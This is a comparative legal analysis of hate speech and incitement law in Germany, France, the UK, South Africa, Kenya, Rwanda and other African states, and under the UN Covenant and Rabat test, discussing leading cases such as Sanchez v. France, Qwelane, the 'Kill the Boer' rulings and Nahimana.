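Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code forbids inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups and other parts of the population, calling for violent or arbitrary measures against them, and attacking their human dignity through insults or malicious defamation. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. The words must be "suited" to disturbing the public peace, so the prosecutor has to show that they were capable of disturbing it, but not that they did or were about to. This weakens the likelihood requirement and removes the imminence requirement.

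Other subsections deal with the Nazi past. One punishes people who publicly approve of, deny or play down Nazi genocide. Another, which parliament added in 2005, punishes those who disturb the public peace and violate the victims' dignity by approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule. In 2022 parliament extended the section to other genocides and to war crimes, following the Framework Decision.

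The 2005 subsection raised a constitutional problem because it banned praise of one regime, and German law normally forbids parliament to restrict speech because of the particular opinion it expresses. In 2005, the authorities banned a memorial rally for Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess in Wunsiedel, the Bavarian town where he was buried. The far-right lawyer who had planned the rally brought the test case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

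In its *Wunsiedel* decision of November 2009, the court upheld both the subsection and the ban. It accepted that the subsection was aimed at a particular opinion, but allowed an exception for propaganda approving of Nazi rule between 1933 and 1945. The judges reasoned that Germany's postwar constitution was designed as the opposite of that regime. Even then, the state may not ban Nazi ideas merely because they are poisonous or disturbing. It can act only when the speech threatens to move from opinion towards intimidation, aggression or lawbreaking.

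In two decisions of June 2018, the same court distinguished denying Nazi crimes from playing them down. It upheld the conviction of Ursula Haverbeck, who had repeatedly denied the Holocaust, because denying proven facts by itself indicated a threat to the public peace. It overturned another man's conviction for playing down Nazi crimes because the lower courts had not shown that his words endangered the peace. German law therefore comes closest to presuming danger when someone makes a false statement of fact, and requires more evidence when the speaker is giving an opinion.

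### France

France's main speech offences are in its press law of 29 July 1881, which applies to public statements by anyone. One provision punishes incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of their origin, ethnicity, nationality, race or religion. The maximum penalty at the time of the leading case was a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

That case began in October 2011, when Julien Sanchez, a local councillor and parliamentary candidate for the French Front National, wrote a Facebook post mocking a rival whose new website was not working. About fifteen comments appeared underneath. One supporter wrote that the rival had "turned NIMES into ALGIERS", where "drug dealers and prostitutes reign supreme". Another, who was working on the campaign, complained of "drug trafficking run by the muslims".

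The first man deleted his comment within a day, after the rival's partner confronted him. Sanchez asked users to be careful about what they wrote but left the other man's comments up, and investigators found them still visible six weeks after the original post. A court in Nîmes convicted all three men and fined them €4,000 each, finding that the comments were likely "to arouse a strong feeling of rejection or hostility" towards Muslims. An appeal court reduced Sanchez's fine to €3,000.

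In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, by thirteen votes to four. The judges relied on the facts that Sanchez had chosen to make the page public during a tense campaign, had managed his party's internet strategy for seven years, and had few comments to check. They also described a sliding scale of responsibility, with fewer duties for a private person than for a local candidate, and more for a national politician.

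French law does not require that a crime be imminent. The test is which feelings the words are likely to arouse, rather than which crime is likely to follow. *Sanchez* also weakens the intent requirement. The courts punished Sanchez for failing to remove other people's words promptly, and did not have to find that he wanted anyone to hate Muslims.

The provision has limits. In *Baldassi and Others v. France* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had violated Article 10 by convicting activists who urged supermarket customers to boycott Israeli products. The French courts had treated the boycott call as incitement to discrimination without showing why a conviction was necessary in the circumstances.

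The press law also makes it a crime to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal dealt with. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down an attempt to extend this to every genocide recognised by French law, including the Armenian genocide. The Council objected that parliament would be punishing people for disputing crimes that it had itself declared to be crimes.

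### The United Kingdom

The Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to publish threatening, abusive or insulting material if the publisher intends to stir up racial hatred, or if the material is likely to do so given all the circumstances. A similar offence covers spoken words. The maximum sentence is seven years. Brandenburg requires both intent and likelihood, while the Act requires only one. The Act also applies to material likely to stir up hatred even if no crime is likely to follow, and it has no imminence requirement.

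Parliament later wrote a narrower rule for hatred based on religion or sexual orientation. The words must be threatening, so insults and abuse are not enough, and the prosecutor must prove intent. An insulting leaflet about an ethnic group can therefore be criminal even if an equally insulting leaflet about a religion is lawful.

The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers statements that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. This includes indirect encouragement, such as glorifying an attack in a way that invites the audience to copy it in present circumstances. The speaker must intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so, which is a lower bar than the US one. It doesn't matter whether anyone was encouraged. Since 2019, the maximum sentence has been fifteen years.

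Lucy Connolly, a childminder married to a Conservative councillor, became the best-known defendant under the 1986 Act. On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, and false rumours spread that he was an asylum seeker. That evening Connolly called on X for mass deportation and told readers to "set fire to all the fucking hotels" housing asylum seekers, adding "for all I care". She deleted the post about three and a half hours later, after it had received 310,000 views. Rioting began the next day, and within a week crowds had attacked hotels where asylum seekers were living.

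Connolly pleaded guilty to publishing the post with intent to stir up racial hatred, and a judge sentenced her to 31 months in prison. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal. She said she had not understood that pleading guilty meant admitting she had intended to incite serious violence. The judges did not believe her and did not consider the sentence manifestly excessive.

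An American prosecutor would have had a much weaker case. Connolly did not name a hotel or time or address a gathered crowd, and she wrote "for all I care", which sounds more like anger than an instruction. But the country was on the edge of riots, and she mentioned a specific method of attack. A US court would have had to decide whether those circumstances made an imminent attack likely and whether she meant to cause one. In England, her guilty plea settled intent, and imminence was not part of the offence.

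Her critics and supporters often compare her with Ricky Jones, a suspended Labour councillor who told an anti-racism rally the following week that the throats of "Nazi fascists" should be cut. A jury acquitted him in August 2025. The comparison is limited because prosecutors charged Jones with a different offence, encouraging violent disorder, and he contested the case at trial.

### Predictability and the chill on politics

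The Strasbourg judges call their approach to hate speech "highly context-specific". They look at how the factors interact, so even a lawyer who knows all of them may be unable to predict the result. In *Norwood v. the United Kingdom* (2004), for example, the Court used Article 17 to reject a complaint from a man who had displayed a poster linking Muslims in Britain with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Féret's "couscous clan" poster made much the same connection, but the judges ruled that Article 17 did not apply to him.

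Sajó warned in his *Féret* dissent that people, judges included, tend to classify opinions they dislike as unacceptable. The wording of the test makes this easier, because "intolerance" has no obvious boundary. Under *Sanchez*, a politician who is responsible for his supporters' comments also has a good reason to delete anything doubtful or close the page to comments. *Grand confusion after Sanchez v. France* argues that the Grand Chamber got the case wrong and that governments could easily misuse its solution against their critics.

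The European Court of Human Rights accepts that no law can settle every case in advance. In *Sanchez*, it held that an offence can be foreseeable even if borderline facts leave room for doubt and no similar case has been prosecuted before. Judge Egidijus Kūris voted with the majority, partly because Sanchez had needed to read so few comments, but he saw merit in a colleague's criticism of the conviction's "dubious foreseeability".

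The majority conceded that criminal liability for online comments can lead people to censor themselves. But they thought hateful posts also threaten other people's rights, and that those people need an effective remedy. They noted that the fine was modest, that Sanchez did not claim to have changed his behaviour, and that the voters of Beaucaire elected him mayor in 2014.

His later career is weak evidence on this point, because a party politician with lawyers and loyal voters is among the people least likely to be frightened into silence by a €3,000 fine. The supporter who deleted his comment as soon as someone complained is probably more typical.

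The Court does overturn convictions, but slowly. It overturned Erbakan's after six years and Perinçek's after eight.

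## What do African laws forbid, and how have courts limited them?

Some African countries passed incitement laws in response to mass violence, such as the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and the killings after Kenya's 2007 election. Other laws come from colonial codes that made it a crime to insult officials or stir up discontent against the government. Prosecutors have used both kinds of law against critics, and courts in several countries have narrowed them or struck them down. South African judges have explained their reasons in particular detail.

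### South Africa: violence and hatred

Section 16 of South Africa's Constitution protects freedom of expression and then lists speech that the right does not cover:

- propaganda for war
- incitement of imminent violence
- advocacy of hatred based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion that amounts to incitement to cause harm.

The drafters required imminence for incitement to violence but not for advocacy of hatred. A speaker who urges a crowd to burn down a migrants' hostel tonight has no constitutional protection. Someone who spends a year telling people to drive out the "vermin" who live there may also be unprotected, although the Brandenburg test would probably protect him.

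The state can also punish speech that isn't on the list if it shows the restriction is reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society. The Constitutional Court applied this rule in *EFF v. Minister of Justice* (2020). Julius Malema leads the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing party that wants the state to expropriate land without compensation. In 2016 he told supporters that if they saw a piece of land they liked, they should occupy it. Prosecutors charged him with inciting trespass under the Riotous Assemblies Act of 1956, an apartheid statute that made it a crime to incite someone to commit "any offence".

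The court ruled against that wording by seven votes to three, in a judgment that appears in Politicsweb's *Riotous Assembly Act* (2020). Chief Justice Mogoeng recalled that under apartheid people had faced prosecution for urging others to break unjust laws. He reasoned that citizens should be free to encourage others to defy a law, because listeners can make up their own minds. The majority still allowed the state to punish incitement to serious crimes, so it inserted the word "serious" before "offence". It gave Parliament two years to fix the section, after which the insertion would become permanent.

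Justice Majiedt and two colleagues would have kept the section as it was. They thought that courts could already dismiss trivial cases and that "serious" was too vague. The vagueness is a problem because the order doesn't define the word, so a politician who urges people to occupy a field can't be sure whether trespass counts. The revised offence is also still much wider than the Brandenburg test allows, because it doesn't require the crime to be imminent. Calling for arson sometime next year could be a crime.

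Malema's remarks about land have also led to civil cases. AfriForum, which campaigns for minority rights and against farm murders, obtained a court order in 2017 forbidding him to call for land occupations, and in August 2026 it accused him of breaching that order (Westerdale, 2026, *AfriForum want Malema held in contempt of court over Stellenbosch land comments*).

### South Africa's hate speech test

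In July 2008 the journalist Jon Qwelane published a newspaper column called "Call me names – but gay is not okay", alongside a cartoon comparing gay people to animals. According to powerlaw.africa's *Constitutional Court rules on the constitutionality of the hate speech provision*, the South African Human Rights Commission received 350 complaints. The Commission took Qwelane to court under the Equality Act, a civil law that allows judges to order an apology, a payment or an end to the speech, but not imprisonment.

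The Act's hate speech section originally covered words that showed an intention to be "hurtful". The Constitutional Court unanimously removed that ground in *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission and Another* (2021). The remaining text covers words that a court can construe as showing a clear intention both to be harmful or incite harm and to promote or propagate hatred. Qwelane's column met this narrower test.

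Legal scholars describe the size of the change differently. Marais (2023), in *Hate Speech in the Equality Act Following the Constitutional Court Judgment*, stresses that the court found the section invalid only to a narrow extent. De Vos, in *Hate speech and the right to freedom of expression*, writes that the judgment considerably narrowed what counts as hate speech. Both descriptions are fair, because the court deleted only one ground but also made clear that hate speech requires both hatred and harm.

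South African judges assess "clear intention" by asking what a reasonable reader would take the speaker to intend. Unlike the American requirement of intent, this test does not depend on what the speaker actually wanted. The judges consider who spoke, in what context and how likely the words were to cause harm or spread hatred. Nobody has to prove that the speech led to an attack, and the harm can be discrimination rather than violence.

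The section also applies to speech that the public never hears. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal, South Africa's second-highest court, upheld a R500,000 order against a businessman who had repeatedly used a racist slur for Black people in conversations with another white man, according to allAfrica's *Private Conversation Is No Shield for Racist Language Such As the K-Word* (2026). The EU's Framework Decision, by contrast, requires states to punish only public incitement. Under the South African ruling, a company could not assume that a racist text is lawful because only one person has read it.

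South Africa has also passed a law that would make hate speech a crime, the *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023* (2023). Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the president signed it in May 2024 but that it still had no start date two years later because the government had not finished the regulations.

### "Kill the Boer"

*Dubula ibhunu*, usually translated as "Kill the Boer", is a song from the struggle against apartheid. "Boer" can mean a farmer or any white Afrikaans-speaker. Malema has sung it at rallies for years, sometimes miming gunfire.

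In 2011 an Equality Court ruled that Malema's singing was hate speech. The parties settled while the appeal was pending, and Malema agreed to encourage his followers to show restraint. AfriForum complained again in 2020 about seven performances since 2016. This time the Equality Court heard ten days of evidence and dismissed the complaint.

Five judges of the Supreme Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with that result in *AfriForum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2024). They asked how a reasonably well-informed person would understand the performances, given the party's land policy, Malema's taste for provocation and the long South African tradition of political song. They concluded that such a person would take the words and the mimed shooting as a call for political change and would not think Malema wanted anyone to shoot farmers. The judges did not treat Malema's own explanation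 of what he meant, or how Afrikaners perceived the song, as decisive.

AfriForum relied on an earlier case in which the same court had treated a T-shirt as incitement to violence. The T-shirt had the words "sKILL ALL WHITES" on it, with the first "s" almost too small to see. The judges distinguished the cases because nothing about the T-shirt gave its message another meaning, whereas Malema was performing a known song with its own history. If a user asked a model for a new song about shooting farmers, the result would probably be closer to the T-shirt, because the song would have no history from which listeners could tell that the lyrics were a metaphor.

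The judges' reasoning is weakest on the last performance. In October 2020, Malema sang in Senekal during protests over the murder of a young farm manager, where EFF and AfriForum supporters faced each other. The judges described the gathering as "highly charged" but saw no reason to treat it differently from a political party's birthday celebration. Their own test includes context and likely impact, and a song about shooting farmers is surely more dangerous at a confrontation over a farm manager's murder. They may still have reached the right result, but they needed to explain why the tension did not matter.

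The Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal by AfriForum in March 2025 because it saw no reasonable prospect of success (Qodashe, 2025, *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling*). A commentator in Daily Maverick (2025) found it astonishing that the highest court had not considered such a controversial case worth a full judgment.

Five months later, Malema lost a different case when Judge Mark Sher of the Equality Court ruled that his remarks at an October 2022 rally were hate speech. Malema had discussed a white man who attacked an EFF member outside a Cape Town school, and told his audience that they must never be afraid to kill because killing is part of a revolution. These were his own words about a real confrontation, and no tradition of protest songs made them less literal. The Mail & Guardian's *EFF to appeal Equality Court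 hate speech ruling against Malema* (2025) reported that the EFF said it would appeal.

On 31 October 2026, just before local elections, Malema told a rally in Soweto that he had never meant the chant literally and that the killing of farmers, white or Black, had to stop. *‘We never called for literal killing’* (Goni, 2026) treats the speech as Malema's attempt to distance himself from the song. Under the objective test, this explanation can't excuse anything he sang earlier, but a well-informed listener would know about it the next time he sings the chant.

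### Kenya after the 2007 election

Kenya wrote its current rules after a disputed presidential election in December 2007. More than 1,100 people died in the ethnic violence that followed, and hundreds of thousands fled their homes. A national commission of inquiry heard that politicians and some local-language radio stations had encouraged hostility between communities.

Parliament responded with the National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008. Section 13 makes it an offence to use or publish threatening, abusive or insulting words if the speaker intends to stir up ethnic hatred, or if the circumstances make ethnic hatred a likely result. The wording is nearly the same as that of Britain's Public Order Act, which also requires either intent or likelihood and does not mention imminence. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of one million shillings or both.

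Kenya's 2010 Constitution supports the offence. Article 33(2) does not protect war propaganda, incitement to violence, hate speech, or advocacy of hatred that amounts to ethnic incitement, vilification or incitement to cause harm. Unlike South Africa's Constitution, it does not require the violence to be imminent, and it leaves "hate speech" undefined.

Section 13 remains Kenya's main hate speech offence, but convictions have been rare, partly because speakers use coded terms. During the 2007 violence, people in the Rift Valley called neighbours from other ethnic groups *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", meaning stains to remove. Before the 2022 election, the commission that monitors hate speech published a list of such terms. The list can warn listeners, but using a listed word is a poor test of guilt, because a historian writing about 2007 also needs to use *madoadoa*.

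Kenyan judges have been less tolerant of laws that protect officials. In 2017 the High Court struck down the offence of undermining the authority of a public officer, after prosecutors used it against the blogger Robert Alai for calling President Uhuru Kenyatta an "adolescent president". The post insulted the president but could not plausibly be read as a call to attack an ethnic group.

### Incitement to genocide

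The most important African case on coded speech came from an international court. In April 1994, after unknown attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane, soldiers, militias and civilians began killing members of the Tutsi minority. They murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Presenters on RTLM, a private radio station that Hutu extremists founded in 1993, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and sometimes named people for listeners to find.

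The United Nations set up a tribunal, which in 2003 convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the station, along with another founder and a newspaper editor. In *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), the tribunal's appeals judges explained what "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" means:

- **Content:** The speaker must directly call for acts of genocide. Stirring up hatred is not enough, and neither is a vague suggestion.
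- **Coded language:** A call can be direct even if it is implicit. The judges ask how the intended audience understood it, given the language, the culture and the events of the time.
- **Intent:** The speaker must want the group, or part of it, destroyed.
- **Result:** The crime is complete once the speaker makes the call in public. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone obeyed.

The judges applied this to broadcasts from 1994, the only year over which the tribunal had authority. They accepted that RTLM had incited ethnic hatred between January and 6 April, when the plane came down, but were not satisfied that it had directly called for genocide in those months. They found that it did so after 6 April. In one broadcast that June, a presenter told listeners how to recognise an enemy: "Just look at his small nose and then break it." The judges held Nahimana responsible for failing to stop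 his staff, but reversed other convictions and cut his sentence from life to thirty years.

This test covers only speech that urges genocide, so it is narrower than the Brandenburg test. Unlike Brandenburg, it doesn't require the violence to be imminent or likely. It also helps with coded speech, such as "cockroach", which can be part of a call to kill in one broadcast and an ordinary word in another.

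A majority went further on persecution, a separate crime against humanity, and held that hate speech could form part of that crime when it accompanied a campaign of violence. Judge Theodor Meron dissented on this point. He thought no one should be convicted for hate speech that fell short of incitement, partly because national laws differ so much on whether to allow such speech.

### How much did hate radio contribute to the killing?

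The tribunal did not have to measure the effect of the broadcasts, but the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott tried to do so in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). He used the fact that a hill between a Rwandan village and the transmitter can block the signal, so two otherwise similar villages may have had very different reception. Comparing people who listened with people who did not would have been misleading, because those who already hated Tutsi were probably more likely to tune in.

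He calculated reception from the terrain and compared it with the number of people whom Rwanda's community courts later prosecuted in each of about a thousand villages. In simplified form, the relationship he estimated was

log y = βr + γx + c

where *y* is the number of people prosecuted in a village, *r* is the share of the village that could receive RTLM, *x* stands for features such as altitude and distance from the transmitter, and *c* captures whatever villages in the same district have in common. If β is positive, villages with better reception had more perpetrators than similar neighbours.

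Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10 per cent of participation in the violence. Militia violence also rose in villages close to those with reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The 10 per cent is a share of the people prosecuted, not of the deaths.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that radio drove the genocide, in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, who more often described being recruited in person by officials and neighbours than responding to a broadcast. He also found that killing began in some areas without any clear prompt from the radio. He concluded that RTLM had a marginal effect, mainly by emboldening extremists and reinforcing what local leaders were telling people.

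Gordon Danning objects to the study's method in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). The study measures where people could have received RTLM rather than who listened, and Danning argues that researchers need to check such estimates against qualitative evidence about what happened in the villages.

If the reception figures were merely imprecise, the true effect would probably be larger than the estimate. Terrain may also have influenced the violence in other ways, which would be a more serious problem. The hills that block a radio signal may also slow a militia or isolate a village from the officials organising the massacre. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for features of the terrain and the distance to roads, but controls cannot rule this out completely.

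His result and Straus's are closer than they first appear, because on either account most perpetrators would have taken part without the radio. Even a tenth is a terrible number in a genocide, and a good reason to outlaw broadcasts like RTLM's. But the finding is weak evidence about the harm from a single leaflet in peacetime, because RTLM broadcast day after day to a frightened population while the government was organising the killing.

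### Regional limits on national laws

Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives everyone the right to express opinions "within the law". The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, requires national laws to meet international standards. Since the 1990s it has rejected a literal reading of Article 9, which would let a government restrict whatever it liked by passing a statute.

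In *Konaté v. Burkina Faso* (2014), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights limited how states can punish speech. Lohé Issa Konaté, a newspaper editor, had published articles accusing a state prosecutor of corruption. Burkina Faso's courts sentenced him to a year in prison for defamation and insult, imposed heavy fines and damages, and suspended his paper for six months. The African Court found that the prison sentence violated the Charter. It held that states may not imprison people for breaking laws on speech and the press except in serious and very exceptional circumstances, such as incitement to international crimes or public incitement to hatred, discrimination or violence. Four judges wanted to rule out criminal defamation altogether.

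In 2019 the African Commission adopted a Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression that separates the two kinds of law more explicitly. Principle 22 tells states to repeal the crimes of sedition, insult and publishing false news, and allows them to restrict speech on grounds of public order or national security only when there is a real risk of harm and a close causal link between the speech and that risk.

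Under Principle 23, states should prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but use criminal law only as a last resort, in the most severe cases. Judges should consider the context, the speaker's status and intent, the content, form and extent of the speech, and the likelihood and imminence of harm. These are essentially the factors in the UN's Rabat test. The principle also protects speech that merely "lacks civility" or offends.

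The Declaration is not a treaty, so its influence depends on courts and governments choosing to follow it. The African Court's judgments are binding, but people can bring cases directly only against states that have agreed to this, and several have withdrawn their agreement.

### Laws used against critics

Rwanda withdrew while the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire was suing it. She had returned from exile in 2010 to run for president. In a speech at the Kigali genocide memorial, she said that it honoured the Tutsi victims of the genocide but that Hutu victims of crimes against humanity also deserved to be remembered. In 2013 Rwanda's Supreme Court sentenced her to fifteen years in prison for conspiring against the government and minimising the genocide.

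In *Ingabire v. Rwanda* (2017) the African Court accepted that a country with Rwanda's history may restrict speech that denies or minimises the genocide. But it ruled that Ingabire's words at the memorial did neither, and that a democracy must tolerate her other criticisms of the government. Her case was stronger than Perinçek's, because he disputed that the killings of Armenians were genocide. The president released her in 2018, and the authorities arrested her again in June 2025 over an alleged plan to incite public disorder.

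Rwanda's law against "genocide ideology" has become more precise since Ingabire first faced charges. The 2008 version could cover mocking or laughing at someone's misfortune, and carried a sentence of ten to twenty-five years. Parliament narrowed it in 2013 and replaced it in 2018. The main offence now requires a public act showing support for destroying a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and carries five to seven years. That definition is clearly about mass violence, but the separate offence of minimising the genocide threatens critics most, because the authorities can accuse anyone who discusses Hutu victims of minimising what happened to the Tutsi.

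Ethiopia's Proclamation 1185/2020, which remains in force, also addresses a real danger. The government introduced it after a series of ethnic attacks, and civil war broke out later that year. The law defines hate speech as speech that deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attack against a person or group because of ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or up to five if an attack follows. The proclamation exempts academic work, news reporting, political criticism, art and religious teaching. But it does not require that harm be likely or imminent, and the phrase "promotes hatred" gives prosecutors wide discretion in a country where parties often organise along ethnic lines.

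Uganda's courts have distinguished between insulting the government and turning groups against each other. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the colonial offence of sedition but upheld the offence of promoting sectarianism. In January 2023 it also struck down section 25 of the Computer Misuse Act, which had punished people for using electronic messages to disturb someone's "peace, quiet or right of privacy". The court found the wording too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. By then, Parliament had added a new offence of sharing information likely to "ridicule, degrade or demean" a person or group, which journalists and activists challenged in the same court.

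Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act began as a law against online harassment. The 2015 version covered "grossly offensive" messages, and false ones sent to cause annoyance, insult or ill will. The Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States ruled that the section violated the African Charter, and in 2022 it ordered Nigeria to amend it. In 2024, Parliament rewrote only the first subsection. That subsection now covers only pornography and messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. Its maximum sentence is still three years. The second subsection, on messages that bully, threaten or harass someone, still carries penalties of up to ten years.

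The rewritten subsection no longer mentions insult. But in September 2025, Nigeria's security service charged Omoyele Sowore, an activist and former presidential candidate, under the amended Act for calling President Bola Tinubu a criminal on social media.

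## Is there a standard that all these systems share?

The closest thing to a common standard is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty covering free speech that the United States, every EU member and most African states have joined. The United States joined with a reservation about its hate speech provision, and the treaty's wording leaves governments a lot of room to interpret it. UN bodies have since explained in more detail how to apply it.

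### The Covenant's two articles on speech

Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to look for, receive and share information and ideas, whatever their subject. Under its third paragraph, a government can restrict that freedom only if it meets three conditions:

1. A law must provide for the restriction, in terms precise enough for people to know what they may say.
2. The restriction must serve a purpose on the article's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
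3. It must be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it.

The Strasbourg judges ask much the same questions, but they give national authorities some discretion in answering them. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) rejects that discretion. The Committee, whose eighteen experts monitor compliance with the Covenant, expects a government to identify the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection" between the threat and the words. The Committee cannot make governments follow its interpretation.

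The second paragraph of Article 20 requires governments to prohibit people from advocating national, racial or religious hatred, but only when this incites others to discrimination, hostility or violence. A government can comply through civil law, without sending anyone to prison. The paragraph does not cover hatred based on sexual orientation, so Article 20 did not oblige South Africa to act against Jon Qwelane's column about gay people.

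"Hostility" is the weakest part of the definition. UN experts have recommended defining both hatred and hostility as intense and irrational emotions of "opprobrium, enmity and detestation". On that definition, "hostility" adds little, because that part of the article would prohibit advocating hatred that incites hatred.

When the United States joined the Covenant in 1992, it declared that Article 20 does not "authorize or require" restrictions on speech that the US Constitution protects. According to *Reservations and Declarations*, eleven European governments objected to other parts of the US ratification, and all eleven opposed keeping the death penalty for crimes committed by children, but none objected to the exception for speech. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists seventeen states with reservations or declarations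 on Article 20. Most concern only a separate ban on war propaganda. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Malta would not promise to pass new laws, though this made little difference in Britain because it already had a law against stirring up racial hatred.

### Criticism of leaders and official history

The Committee gives political criticism especially strong protection. It says that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that people may legitimately criticize even heads of state. It has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws, which punish people for insulting a monarch, and about laws against disrespecting officials or flags. By this standard, Thais should be as free to mock their king as their local mayor. Thailand has joined the Covenant, but its law still allows up to fifteen years in prison for insulting the king.

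The Committee also considers laws that "penalize the expression of opinions about historical facts" incompatible with the Covenant. Taken literally, that position rules out general bans on genocide denial, including some that European courts accept. But in 1996 the Committee had upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. The two positions are consistent only if states may punish denial for stirring up hatred but not simply for being false.

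### The Rabat test applied to a leaflet

The Rabat Plan of Action proposes six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime. Experts produced it at a meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, after UN workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. They had found that governments often failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws against minorities. The plan appears in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). The Carter Center, an American human rights organisation, quotes later UN guidance under which speech must satisfy all six factors.

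Suppose a council candidate delivers a leaflet to 2,000 homes: "The Syrian families on Station Road are criminals. Make them leave before summer." A month earlier, someone set fire to a refugee hostel in the town. A court would consider:

- **Context:** The court looks at social and political conditions when she distributed the leaflet. The fire counts against her because readers know that someone has already attacked refugees.
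- **Speaker:** A candidate has more standing with voters than an anonymous resident, though less than the mayor.
- **Intent:** She must mean to incite discrimination, hostility or violence. Recklessness is not enough. She might say she only wanted the council to rehouse the families, and "make them leave" is vague enough to allow that.
- **Content and form:** She names a street and accuses every Syrian family on it of crime, without offering evidence. She does not say how anyone should make them leave.
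- **Extent:** The leaflet reaches much of the town, including neighbours who could easily act on it.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** There must be a reasonable probability that the leaflet would lead fairly directly to action against the families. Nobody needs to have acted yet.

Intent would be the main obstacle to a conviction. If her messages to campaign staff showed that she hoped residents would frighten the families away, a court could reasonably find that the leaflet met the test. Without those messages or the recent fire, the court probably would not. The families might still have a civil claim, since the Plan separates crimes from speech that justifies only a lawsuit or an administrative penalty, and from speech that is intolerant but should remain lawful.

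The Plan is unclear about whether "before summer" is soon enough. The name of the final factor includes imminence, but its explanation requires only a reasonable probability of action. Elsewhere the Plan recommends a definition of incitement that requires "an imminent risk". Two judges could therefore disagree about whether the danger from the same leaflet was close enough.

The test is still stricter than many national laws. Britain's racial hatred offence, for example, does not always require intent.

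### When national law conflicts with human rights

The Covenant binds governments. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously, also address companies. The 31 principles cover the state's duty to protect people, companies' responsibility to respect their rights, and remedies for victims.

Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces the rule that companies should look for ways to honour human rights when they face conflicting requirements. Under the same principle, companies should obey applicable law and treat any risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a risk of breaking the law.

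This does not require companies to ignore every unjust law. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists several options: complying in a different way, challenging the law, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. If a government orders a social network to delete a cartoon of the president, the company might contest the order in court. If it loses, it could hide the cartoon only in that country and tell users why. By leaving, the company would avoid taking part in censorship, but it could deprive the president's critics of a place to publish.

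The principles don't specify when a company should refuse to comply. One company could block the cartoon and another could leave the country, and both could say they had followed Principle 23.

### Two decisions about violent language

Meta's Oversight Board uses the Covenant and the Guiding Principles to decide what the company should allow. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon attacking Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, with a caption that included *marg bar Khamenei*, literally "death to Khamenei". Meta removed the post as a threat.

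The Board reversed the decision in January 2023. It reasoned that Iranians commonly used the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei" and that the user was protesting against a repressive government. The Board contrasted the post with "death to" statements about American politicians during the Capitol riot of January 2021. Those politicians were in obvious danger, and English speakers don't usually use the phrase as a political slogan.

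The other case began in January 2023, when Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, streamed a speech on Facebook. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and threatened to send gangsters to their homes. He then said he was not inciting anyone to use force. Meta left the video up because it was newsworthy. In June, a month before a national election, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

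The Iranian slogan sounds more violent than Hun Sen's threats, but the user had little power to hurt Khamenei. Hun Sen had ruled for decades and could plausibly carry out his threats, so the Board was right to give his disclaimer little weight. Newsworthiness was also a poor reason to keep the video, because a threat is usually more newsworthy when the speaker is more powerful. However, the Board was deciding whether to remove a post, which needs less justification than sending its author to prison.

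### How the tests compare

The European column below combines the Strasbourg court's approach with national laws, which vary. The South African column describes the civil hate speech rule in the Equality Act.

| | US: Brandenburg | Europe | South Africa: Equality Act | Rabat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Required; recklessness is not enough | Relevant; some laws do not require it | Judged by what a reasonable reader would infer | Required; recklessness is not enough |
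| **Imminence** | Required | Not generally required | Not required | Considered with likelihood; wording unclear |
| **Likelihood** | Lawless action must be likely | Usually considered; some laws ask only whether hatred is likely | Considered when judging the words | Reasonable probability of action against the group |
| **Protected group** | None needed | Varies; the EU minimum includes race, religion and ethnic origin | Includes race, gender, religion and sexual orientation | National, racial or religious |
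| **Speaker's status** | Not a separate requirement | Politicians may have greater responsibility | Considered as context | A separate factor |

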